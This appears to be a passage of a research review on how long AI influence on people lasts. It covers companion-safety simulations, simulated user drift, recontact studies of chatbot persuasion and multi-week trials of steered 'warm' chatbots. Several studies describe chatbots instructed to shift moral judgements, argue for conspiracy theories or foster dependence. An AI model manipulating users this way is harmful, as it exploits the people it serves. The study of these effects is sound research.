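The main measure is the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far is at least as high as its score on day 1. If *s*₁ is the score on day 1, *s*₂ the score on day 2 and so on, a trial counts on day *t* when

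(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t ≥ s₁

A trial with scores of 4, 4 and 3 counts on the first two days but not on the third, when its average falls to 3.67. By day 30, the share of trials that still counted ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the fall came in the first 20 days. After that, the overall share dropped by only another 1.39 percentage points, a net loss of six of the 432 trials. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate the risks, and that estimates settle only after about 20 days, or 140 turns at seven a day.

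### Why the share would fall anyway

The share starts at 100% because the average on day 1 is the day-1 score. After that, ordinary variation alone can lower it. The table shows three invented companions that never get better or worse. Each scores 3 or 4 at random every day, and they differ only in how often they score 4.

| Days with a score of 4 | Average score | Share on day 2 | Share on day 10 | Share on day 20 | Share on day 30 |
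|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8 | 84% | 31% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 84% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The safest companion has the worst result because it usually starts with a 4, the highest possible score, so a single later 3 permanently puts its average below the starting level. The middle companion ends at 50%, close to the 47% that the six real models averaged on day 30.

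This may also explain some of the differences between age groups. Companions were least safe with young adults, averaging about 2.64, yet those trials held up best against their day-1 scores. Trials with adolescents had one of the two highest safety averages, about 3.17, but held up worst. Shen and colleagues infer that risks to adolescents build up gradually, but high starting scores would push the results in the same direction. Llama-4-Maverick played the adolescents and no other group, so the choice of model could also account for part of the difference.

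The 20-day figure has a similar problem. Each new score has less weight in a running average as the days add up, and by day 21 that weight is only one twenty-first. The team also used how much further the curve would fall before day 30 to judge whether it had settled, and that amount must reach zero on day 30 whatever the companions do. In a 90-day simulation, the curve might have settled later. Researchers should therefore not treat 140 turns as the length at which a safety test becomes reliable.

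### What turns one simulated day into the next

Between one day's conversation and the next, the program takes five steps:

1. A memory agent summarises the dialogue as a neutral record of what the user and companion said and did.
2. The director reads the dialogue and decides how much each of the user's psychological variables has changed. For a small child who may mistake the companion for a living thing, these include separation anxiety and craving for attachment.
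3. A scriptwriting model drafts three possible events for the next day, and the director picks one by a partly random process.
4. Another model turns the updated variables into an inner monologue, which guides what the simulated user says.
5. The memory agent retrieves the three most relevant memories and gives them to the simulated user, the scriptwriter and the companion.

Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the update itself is simple:

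tomorrow's value = today's value + the director's change

The change can be at most 0.2 in either direction, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers chose and defined the variables, wrote the criteria for changing them and set the limit, while the director supplies the actual numbers.

Shen and colleagues intend the limit to prevent implausibly abrupt changes, but it would still let a child go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. The formula also doesn't model forgetting. If the director raises attachment by 0.2 on day 3, the full increase remains until the director lowers it. Nor does the formula depend on how long a day is, so relabelling the days as weeks would turn the same numbers into a seven-month study.

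To check the Judge, three experts rescored 100 episodes without seeing its scores. Their consensus agreed with it at 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts also helped choose which models would play each age group, partly by how age-appropriate their language was. These checks support the scoring of the companions' replies and the believability of the users' speech, but Shen and colleagues report no comparison between the simulated users' day-to-day changes and those of real children or adults.

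### Two readings of the result

The results may mean that companions behave worse as a simulated relationship goes on. This is a claim about propensity, the part of the problem that Steinhardt would use simulations to study. If the director makes a teenager more dependent and the companion then encourages the dependence, researchers learn something about how that companion treats dependent teenagers. But for the reasons above, the share of trials above their day-1 level is weak evidence of a decline. Average scores for each day would be a more direct test.

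Even a clear decline would not show whether the length of the relationship caused it. On day 20 the companion has only three short memories of the past, and the user's state has changed. A seven-turn test that began with that user might therefore reveal the same fault.

The study can't show that people change in these ways over about 20 days with a companion, because the change in the user was an input to the simulation. If the director had made smaller changes, the simulated user would have changed more slowly, and the study includes no measurements of real people that could show which speed is right.

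### How much the update rule matters

A smaller simulation shows how a result can depend on the size of the updates to each simulated person's state. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated 20 students for up to 50 days. A student under stress might confide in a friend, keep the worry private or consult a chatbot. The chatbot had one of six response styles, such as affirming everything or blaming the student. After each consultation, a language model determined how much the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI changed.

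At first, the affirming chatbot seemed to reduce stress slightly compared with having no AI. When Tamai and Dan reran the simulation with the model's updates multiplied by 0.3 and by 0.1, the effect reversed. Consulting the chatbot now relieved less stress than confiding in a friend, because the relief from a friend was set by a fixed rule and was not scaled down. They had not calibrated the updates against human judgments or the fixed rules, so we can't tell from the simulation which result to prefer.

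The affirming chatbot's effects on dependence and self-reliance kept their direction when the updates were multiplied by 0.3. But the simulation's rules account for much of this result. Without the chatbot, a student's dependence could never rise and self-reliance could never fall, so almost any chatbot that raised dependence and lowered self-reliance would look harmful by comparison. Once dependence reached 0.40, the student also sent the chatbot the same message at every consultation, saying that they felt calmest when talking to it. Tamai and Dan point out these built-in mechanisms and say that their numbers do not measure effects on people.

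### Scripted drift

A gradual change in a simulated user is scripted if the designer or a program schedules it, generated if a language model produces it as the simulation runs, and estimated if it comes from measurements of people. Theater-Stage-Judge uses generated change within scripted limits.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a test of AI assistants' memory that uses scripted drift. A program schedules when each of ten personas gains, revises or drops a preference, an activity or a goal. Language models then write conversations that reveal these changes, and three other models must agree that each conversation contains the right change. In the three-month version, each persona averages 1,991 sessions, or about 22 a day, and 1,171 scheduled additions, updates and deletions.

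Simulating the user is a good way to test whether an assistant keeps up with changing preferences, because the researchers know exactly what the user wants at every point. All 14 setups Uddin and colleagues tested were worse at remembering in the three-month version than in the one-week version. Of 25 bad recommendations they examined, 16 were based on preferences the user had since dropped.

The assistant can't influence such a user, however. If the schedule has someone tire of Christopher Nolan's films in the fifth week, that will happen whether the assistant recommended them every day or never mentioned them. With a real person, constant recommendations might have delayed or hastened the change.

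### Drift generated by a model

In a simulation with generated drift, the AI system can influence the user, but a language model determines how strongly. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues studied how a recommender's choices can narrow when it learns from users' reactions to its earlier choices. They simulated nearly 25,000 shoppers on two sets of products, starting each from a real Amazon purchase history.

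In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows a shopper five products, the shopper picks one, and the recommender retrains on everyone's choices. The shopper has a short-term memory of the last five cycles and a long-term record of all of them. Every five cycles, a language model reviews the full record and rewrites the shopper's profile, keeping the original profile as an anchor. The starting tastes come from real people, but the language model generates the changes, and it rewrites the profile at most three times.

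Recommendations generally became narrower, though less so with recommenders that generate a product's code piece by piece than with those that score each product separately. The study measured what the recommenders showed, so it doesn't establish that the shoppers' tastes narrowed too. The shoppers also had to pick one of the five products every time, whereas a bored person could leave. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the shoppers against real interactions or tie a cycle to any particular length of time. They present the results as comparisons between recommenders rather than estimates of real-world narrowing.

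Even when a simulation has a calendar, a language model may get the pace of life wrong. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of work and home life and let the model add or drop characters' goals and interests. In early runs, characters finished months-long research projects within days. The model also tended to produce successful outcomes, even when it was instructed to consider setbacks.

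Gong and colleagues now break long goals into tasks that fit the time available. The model also writes several possible outcomes, from bad to good, and the program picks one at random with equal probability. This makes progress less smooth, but the team chose the equal probabilities rather than basing them on measured failure rates. The team scores whether a simulated life is coherent and keeps developing, and says that these scores do not measure resemblance to real individuals.

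Few studies directly compare simulated users with real people over weeks or months. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They listed the kinds of interests each person showed each day and measured how much the list changed by the next day, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. The real users averaged 0.63, while simulated users in LoCoMo, a dataset of long synthetic conversations, averaged 0.17.

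That comparison is rough, since people come across more subjects while scrolling through videos than they bring up in conversation. It also measures daily variety rather than lasting change. Someone who watches cookery on Monday and football on Tuesday may have liked both for years. Still, the comparison suggests that a simulated user can be much too steady from day to day. Longer histories may not fix this. When Chen and colleagues gave models more than 32,000 tokens of a user's past, the models' predictions of that user's behaviour did not reliably improve.

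### State models from psychology

Another approach bases the simulated user on a psychological theory of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a network of causes. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, leaving them more isolated and therefore more anxious. One model, the Observer, builds the network from a description of the user. Another, the Actor, notes which parts of the network are active, then writes what the user says.

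GPT-5 expanded 516 published psychotherapy case reports into 3,096 patient profiles and wrote the example networks that the Observer learned from. At the start of a conversation, the program marks between 1% and 16% of the links as hidden, and something the chatbot says may activate them later. For example, a patient who begins to trust the chatbot might then open up about a problem.

The case reports give this simulator a firmer basis than an invented persona. But the Actor still generates the drift, because it determines when a link becomes active. Much of the apparent change is also disclosure, since the complete network exists from the start and the conversation gradually reveals more of it. The links show what tends to lead to what, but not how quickly. The loop between anxiety and isolation could take an evening or a year to make someone noticeably worse.

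The SimAI team asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to interview its simulated patients for 15 minutes each. The interviewers rated the patients' authenticity at an average of 4.60 out of 5, the highest of four simulators. An experienced clinician can probably tell whether a patient is believable in an interview, but can't tell from a 15-minute conversation whether the patient's state three months later would be realistic. Li and colleagues say their simulator still needs validation against records of people's interactions over time.

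### Drift taken from real chat logs

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, came closest to estimated drift. They asked people to donate at least six months of conversations with ordinary chatbots and used 22 people's histories, with a median of 364 sessions each. A language model extracted facts about each person's life and combined them into stages. The simulated user then went through these stages across 60 sessions with an AI assistant that kept its own memory.

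The team combined the 22 histories with different tones of voice and levels of health knowledge to make 1,584 personas, and used these in 14,256 simulations. In two thirds of the simulations, a mental-health crisis interrupted the conversations halfway through. Both the crises and what followed were scripted. Each time a user brought the crisis up again, the program chose a script with fixed probabilities: 50% for recovery, 20% for stalled progress, 20% for mixed feelings, and 10% for claiming to be fine while still showing distress. Min and colleagues say that these figures are design choices, not estimates of how often people recover in each way.

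In the simulations, 7.4% of the assistant's advice after a crisis came too early for the user's stage of recovery, compared with 2.3% in similar but calmer parts of the same conversations. This comparison is more convincing than measuring every later day against a single first score, because the calm stretches came from the same simulated relationships.

In a blind check, reviewers judged 87.9% of simulated messages faithful to the persona, compared with 88.0% of the donors' real messages. This suggests that the simulator can write like the person in the profile, but the check didn't test whether the simulator can predict what that person will want next month. Min and colleagues think simulations are much better at showing what an AI system would do than what an individual would do.

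Longer and more accurate logs would not completely solve the problem, because a log covers only the chatbot that the person used. Suppose the accountant donates six months of conversations in which she gradually warms to nursing. A simulator could reproduce that change with any chatbot, even one that argued against nursing in every session.

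## One conversation, then a later measurement: how long induced beliefs last in people

In a recontact study, researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one and question them again later. Comparing the groups can show what people would have come to want without the chatbot, at least for a single conversation, something a chat log can't do. Results vary widely, from an effect that had mostly gone after a week to one that seemed undiminished after two months.

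### Political attitudes after one month and after ten

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 UK adults about political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, the team recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month in an experiment on American voters.

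Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten), 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

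The later figures are imprecise. The AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. The human persuaders' remaining effect could be anywhere from zero to 1.9 points, or up to 26% of the original. So although the AI was still 1.5 points ahead, the study doesn't establish that its influence fades more slowly than a person's. The study does weaken a common objection to persuasion experiments, that participants only tell researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect produced that way would be unlikely to last for months.

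### Conspiracy theories and psychology myths after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group. The team found no significant change from that level after ten days or two months.

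*Science* later published an expression of concern because the screening criteria had been applied differently in the paper and the published analysis (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their revised summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The 16.8 points come from the original analysis, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its persistence.

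*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) adapted the method to misconceptions about psychology, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. It assigned 375 people to a corrective conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a textbook-style passage or a neutral chat. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconceptions was 36.6 points lower in the corrective group than in the neutral group. The gap was 29.1 points after ten days and 20.0 after two months, so 55% of the effect remained. The corrective conversation had as many rounds as the one in the conspiracy experiment and a larger immediate effect, but a smaller share of that effect lasted.

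After two months, the AI's advantage over the textbook had fallen only from 9.8 points to 8.1. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the advantage had diminished. It was no longer statistically significant, but in a sample of this size, that is weak evidence that the two methods converged.

### Feelings, moral judgements and humility

Warmth towards political opponents faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats talk for five minutes either to a chatbot playing a typical Republican or to one that debated with them about cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to the "Republican" rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly on a 100-point scale than the others did. A week later the difference was 1.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Many ratings were bunched near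 the bottom of the scale, which breaks an assumption behind comparing averages, so the team also compared people's ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained.

Other effects showed no clear loss after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on whether reflecting with an AI could make people more intellectually humble, meaning readier to accept that they might be wrong. The gain over the control group was the same after 14 days as at first, but the margin of error is wide enough that the effect could have shrunk by about half.

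In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong talked with a chatbot about wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The chatbot was instructed to make their judgements either stricter or more lenient. The changes lasted two weeks and seemed to grow. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a shift towards judging by moral rules partly faded, while a shift towards judging by consequences didn't change significantly.

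The table includes two further outcomes, distress after a breakup and donations to charity, which come up below.

| Study | Outcome | Interval | Early effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards opponents | 1 week | 9.75 | 1.03 | 11%, or 21% by ranks |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | 0.19 | 0.19 | About 100% |
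| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements (leniency) | 14–16 days | 0.47 | 0.47 | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | 1 month | – | – | 36% and 42% |
| Menzel and colleagues | Breakup distress | 36 days | 5.4 (at 7 days) | 2.9 | 54% of the 7-day effect |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.0 | 55% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | 16.8 | No significant change | About 100% |
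| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | 4.5 months | 21.3 | Not detectable | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political attitudes, AI | Median 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political attitudes, human persuaders | Median 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

### When the comparison group changes

The effect of a conversation can shrink without anyone relapsing if the comparison group catches up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) gave 121 people a 20-minute session with a chatbot that helped them reinterpret a breakup, while another 133 only filled in surveys. Distress had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group after a week, and by 2.9 points more after about 36 days.

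But the chatbot group had kept its improvement. Its distress was 9.2 points below the starting level after a week and 9.8 points below after a month. Over the same period, the comparison group's improvement grew from 3.7 points to 7.3. The session may have mostly sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. If a simulated user stayed heartbroken until a chatbot helped, the same session would appear to have a permanent effect.

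Something similar happened with the psychology myths. Among people who completed every survey, average belief in the neutral group fell from 85.4 to 75.4 over two months, while belief in the corrective group rose only from 52.3 to 57.1. About two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between the groups therefore came from the neutral group. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be milder when people answer again. If that explains the fall, the corrective group's ratings should have drifted down too, and their small rise understates how much they relapsed. The averages also fit a second explanation, that people in the neutral group looked up the answer, in which case those in the corrective group had less left to learn.

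In the moral-judgement experiment, some of the apparent growth in the effect disappears after subtracting the changes seen with neutral conversations. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings of wrongdoing on a nine-point scale fell by 0.50 points immediately and by 0.67 after two weeks. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell, by 0.03 and 0.20, which leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

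### Fast fading, then slow

The two sets of political experiments give a rough idea of how influence fades over time. Suppose it fades at a constant rate and 39% is left after a month, the midpoint of the 2025 figures. The share left after ten months would be

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

If fading were constant, an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to a thousandth of a point. The 2026 study found that about 14% of the effect was left. Even 3%, the bottom of its plausible range, is hundreds of times more than would remain under constant fading.

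The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different participants and mostly different models. Some people in the later study had also waited only five months. But fading at a constant rate would leave only 0.9% after five months, so the difference in timing can't explain the gap. Influence probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

If 39% of the effect remains after one month and 14% after ten, it falls by 61% in the first month and then by an average of 11% of what remains each month. Weekly retention would be about 0.81 during the first month and 0.97 later, whereas the formula for 12 weekly sessions used the same value throughout.

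Even these two points don't determine the curve. In the table, "slow fading" means the effect keeps losing 11% a month after the first month. "Permanent remainder" means 14% of the effect never fades and the rest disappears at a constant rate.

| Time since the conversation | Slow fading | Permanent remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 39% |
| 3 months | 31% | 16% |
| 10 months | 14% | 14% |
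| 20 months | 4% | 14% |

A follow-up at three months could help to tell the two curves apart. An experiment that ends with the conversation can't, because both curves start at 100%. The average also hides differences between people. Everyone might keep a small part of the change, or most people might lose all of it while a few change their minds permanently. These outcomes are very different for a chatbot company worried about lasting harm.

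### Why some changes last longer

The evidence is mixed on whether factual beliefs last while feelings fade. The conspiracy and misconception experiments fit this pattern, as does the loss of warmth towards Republicans within a week. Intellectual humility doesn't fit, because it isn't a belief about a particular fact, yet it showed no detectable loss after two weeks. The studies also differ in their participants, chatbots and follow-up intervals, so the type of outcome is only one possible reason why some effects lasted longer than others.

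Another possibility is that new information lasts longer than a change of mood. A good mood from a pleasant conversation could be gone by the evening, while a new fact may stay with someone. But mood is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The chatbots that played Republicans differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbots more in contradicting stereotypes than in being friendly. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the two kinds of chatbot were about equally friendly, but only the "Republican" increased warmth. New information may have produced most of the warmth without making it last.

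Information clearly matters for the immediate effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Some theories of persuasion predict that a fast stream of claims will have a short-lived effect, because people have less chance to think about each one. In the follow-up, the AI instead retained at least as large a share of its effect as the slower human persuaders did, but both shares are uncertain, so this is a weak test.

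Corbett and Tangen suggest that a conversation can make a correction feel easy to follow, so people readily accept it at the time. Without reinforcement, the old belief may return. This could explain why someone accepts a tutor's correction but later repeats the myth. It doesn't explain why the conspiracy beliefs stayed weaker after a correction that was also delivered in conversation.

What people encounter afterwards may matter more than anything in the conversation. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing may not see a new argument for it for months, but a Democrat who has warmed to Republicans may read something infuriating about them the next morning. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected the effect to fade substantially because people build up attitudes to the other party over years, and media coverage presumably reinforces them daily.

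There is direct evidence that later counter-arguments can undo an AI's influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants' belief rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the increase. The researchers made sure that participants saw a correction. In ordinary life, someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may never look for a correction, or may go back to the same chatbot to hear more about the theory.

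A simulated user could show the same reversal if its prompt included the correction, but the designer would have to decide how often corrections arrive.

### Choices after the conversation

Most of these studies measure ratings, but two followed people's later behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in their final experiment a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence. About 4.5 months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither effect was detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a plausible range from 5.0 pence ahead to 2.2 pence behind.

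Some people may have thought as highly of the charity as before but felt they had already given, so this result doesn't prove that people had stopped caring about it. Still, a persuader who wants a second donation apparently can't rely on the first conversation to produce it.

A hospital experiment in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, found longer-lasting effects on behaviour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Access raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and cut the share that ended in a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. In the months after the experiment, patients who had been given access were still 1.6 points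 more likely to have tests, but the fall in prescriptions had faded.

Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so its effect on those who did was presumably several times larger. Chen and colleagues describe the later evidence as suggestive, and it doesn't show that patients had come to prefer tests, because doctors help make these decisions and one test can lead to another. But the two effects came from the same conversations and lasted for different lengths of time, so a single retention figure can't describe all of a conversation's effects.

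### People who don't come back

Follow-up surveys can overstate retention by missing people whose views changed back. Suppose a chatbot moves each of 100 people by 10 points, and two months later 50 of them have kept the whole change and 50 have lost it. True retention is 50%. If all 50 who kept the change answer the second survey but only 30 of the others do, the average change among the 80 who answer is 6.25 points, and retention appears to be about 63%.

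Costello and colleagues handled missing follow-ups with a deliberately pessimistic assumption. In their original analysis of the first experiment, they counted the 14% of participants who hadn't completed the follow-up as having returned to their starting belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar for people who dropped out before giving their first rating after the conversation, but that doesn't account for people missing a month later.

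The 2026 follow-up in the UK reached roughly two thirds of the people in the attitude experiments. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. Hackenburg and colleagues weighted the responses to account for people who didn't answer, and calculated how far uneven dropout could have changed the result. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held up in both analyses. These checks support the comparison between persuaders more than the retention figure itself, since people who forget a conversation may be less likely to return whichever persuader they had. The team hadn't preregistered the follow-up (publicly committed to an analysis beforehand), but they used the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate results.

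Uneven dropout is more of a concern in Corbett and Tangen's experiment. By two months they had lost 20% of the neutral group, compared with 11% of the corrective group and 8% of the textbook group. Those who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that their beliefs later changed in the same way. In the breakup trial, a third of participants were missing after a week, at similar rates in both groups. Lira Luttges and colleagues reached 84% of their participants after a week, and the groups didn't differ significantly, so dropout is unlikely to explain why so much of the warmth disappeared.

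### Simulated users and the human curve

No published study seems to have tested whether simulated users reproduce a human decay curve like these. Even Pohl and colleagues, who paired each simulated user with a real person, took their second rating right after participants read the comments.

The closest experiment is probably *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which tested whether AI agents kept a new stance on a controversial claim after eight unrelated interactions. With GPT and Mistral models, every persuasion tactic made lasting changes more common. The Llama model often changed its stance and kept the new one even when the experimenters used no particular tactic. The experiment shows that a model can keep or lose a new stance as its context grows. But the agents weren't imitating particular people, and eight interactions don't correspond to any number of days, so it doesn't show that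 models do this at a human rate.

A simulation could reproduce the average curve and still be wrong about individuals, as in the tests of single updates. It would also need a realistic comparison group, because some real effects shrink as the people in that group catch up. Researchers could check both by comparing simulated and human ratings at each follow-up, for each person and on average.

### One exposure and repeated exposure

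None of these studies estimates whether people become less or more responsive to repeated attempts at persuasion, or whether a reminder makes an earlier change last longer. Many participants in the 2026 political experiments had several conversations, but within each experiment these were about different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. The 1.9 points left after ten months could be a reasonable estimate for someone who talks to a persuasive AI once, but could seriously underestimate the effect on someone who talks to it every week.

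## Trials in which people use a chatbot for weeks: habituation, attachment and changing wants

To study the effects of repeated use, researchers have had people talk to a chatbot several times a week for up to four weeks. Most of these trials concern companionship and personal advice, unlike an eight-week field experiment on covert political persuasion. In the largest of these trials, participants found a warm, friendly chatbot slightly less engaging over the month but grew sadder about parting from it, and their wellbeing hardly changed.

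### A dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 UK adults chatbots that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot makes jokes, expresses emotions, signals that it cares about the user and claims to have had experiences, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

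All the chatbots were versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which works in layers that each represent the text as long lists of numbers. The team collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a "steering vector". Adding this vector at one of the layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The team set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ, which was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

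Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. In one test, a user asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to change its style. Chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25.

Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters such as their health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. Half of the chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations. The team randomly assigned the dose, the topic and whether the chatbot received summaries.

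The measures follow a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but someone can keep reaching for their phone while enjoying it less and less. For liking, after every conversation participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. For wanting, every Friday they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. At the start and end of the month, they also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future.

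### Liking fell and wanting rose

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Only about half of this change was habituation. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19 points per session. Helpfulness ratings showed no such trend and were about the same for both kinds of chatbot throughout.

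Sadness at the end of the week was 6.0 points higher with the warm chatbots, averaged over the month. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may be a reaction to the ending rather than steadily growing attachment. All participants faced that ending, so it can't by itself explain why the gap between warm and cold chatbots widened, but the widening was only just statistically significant.

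At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one (plausible range 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers at the start. This rating is closer to a measure of changed wants than most attitude measures in persuasion experiments, but it is still people's prediction of their own behavior.

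Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either finish or spend extra time saying goodbye. Of all participants, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest with moderately warm chatbots, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the overall difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot liked it less afterwards.

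The team estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Liking rose as wanting fell in 14%, and wanting rose as liking fell in 23%, a pattern that suggests growing dependence. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this last pattern. When warm chatbots with personal topics were compared with cold ones with political topics, the difference was one more in every 11. These categories depend only on the direction of each trend, so they include people whose feelings barely changed. The surge of sadness in the last week would also have pushed some people into the "wanting rose" groups.

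### More warmth is not always more influence

The effects didn't increase steadily with the dose. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The team described such curves with an equation of the form

rating = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

in which b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are negative. At λ = 0.5, the squared term has a quarter of the weight it has at λ = 1 and the cubed term an eighth, so the benefit of warmth outweighs the drawbacks. At full dose the drawbacks catch up, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a machine is so emotional or claims to have lived a life.

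An experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak. The peak is also close to the warmth of ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28.

Averaged over the month, the dose that people found most engaging also increased their wish for AI companionship the most. A company that trained a chatbot only on ratings of single conversations could therefore end up increasing future demand, even though the training never rewarded it.

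### What the first session would have predicted

A single session can't show how much a user's liking for a chatbot will change over weeks, so anyone who uses one to forecast a month has to assume a trend. The mere-exposure effect, for example, suggests that liking rises with use. That would have been right for the cold chatbots but wrong for the warm ones, which users came to like less.

The effect of personal topics on engagement reverses over time. After the first conversation, people who discussed personal matters found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than those who discussed politics. This lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. On that trend, it disappears around session 13, and by session 20 personal conversations are about 1.6 points less engaging. A simulated user that perfectly copied people's first-session ratings would therefore favour the topic that ended up less engaging.

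A single-session trial can also miss an effect. Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions roughly a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship (1.3 points, compared with 5.8 in the main trial). Its effect on the belief that AI is actually conscious was likewise detectable only after a month of conversations.

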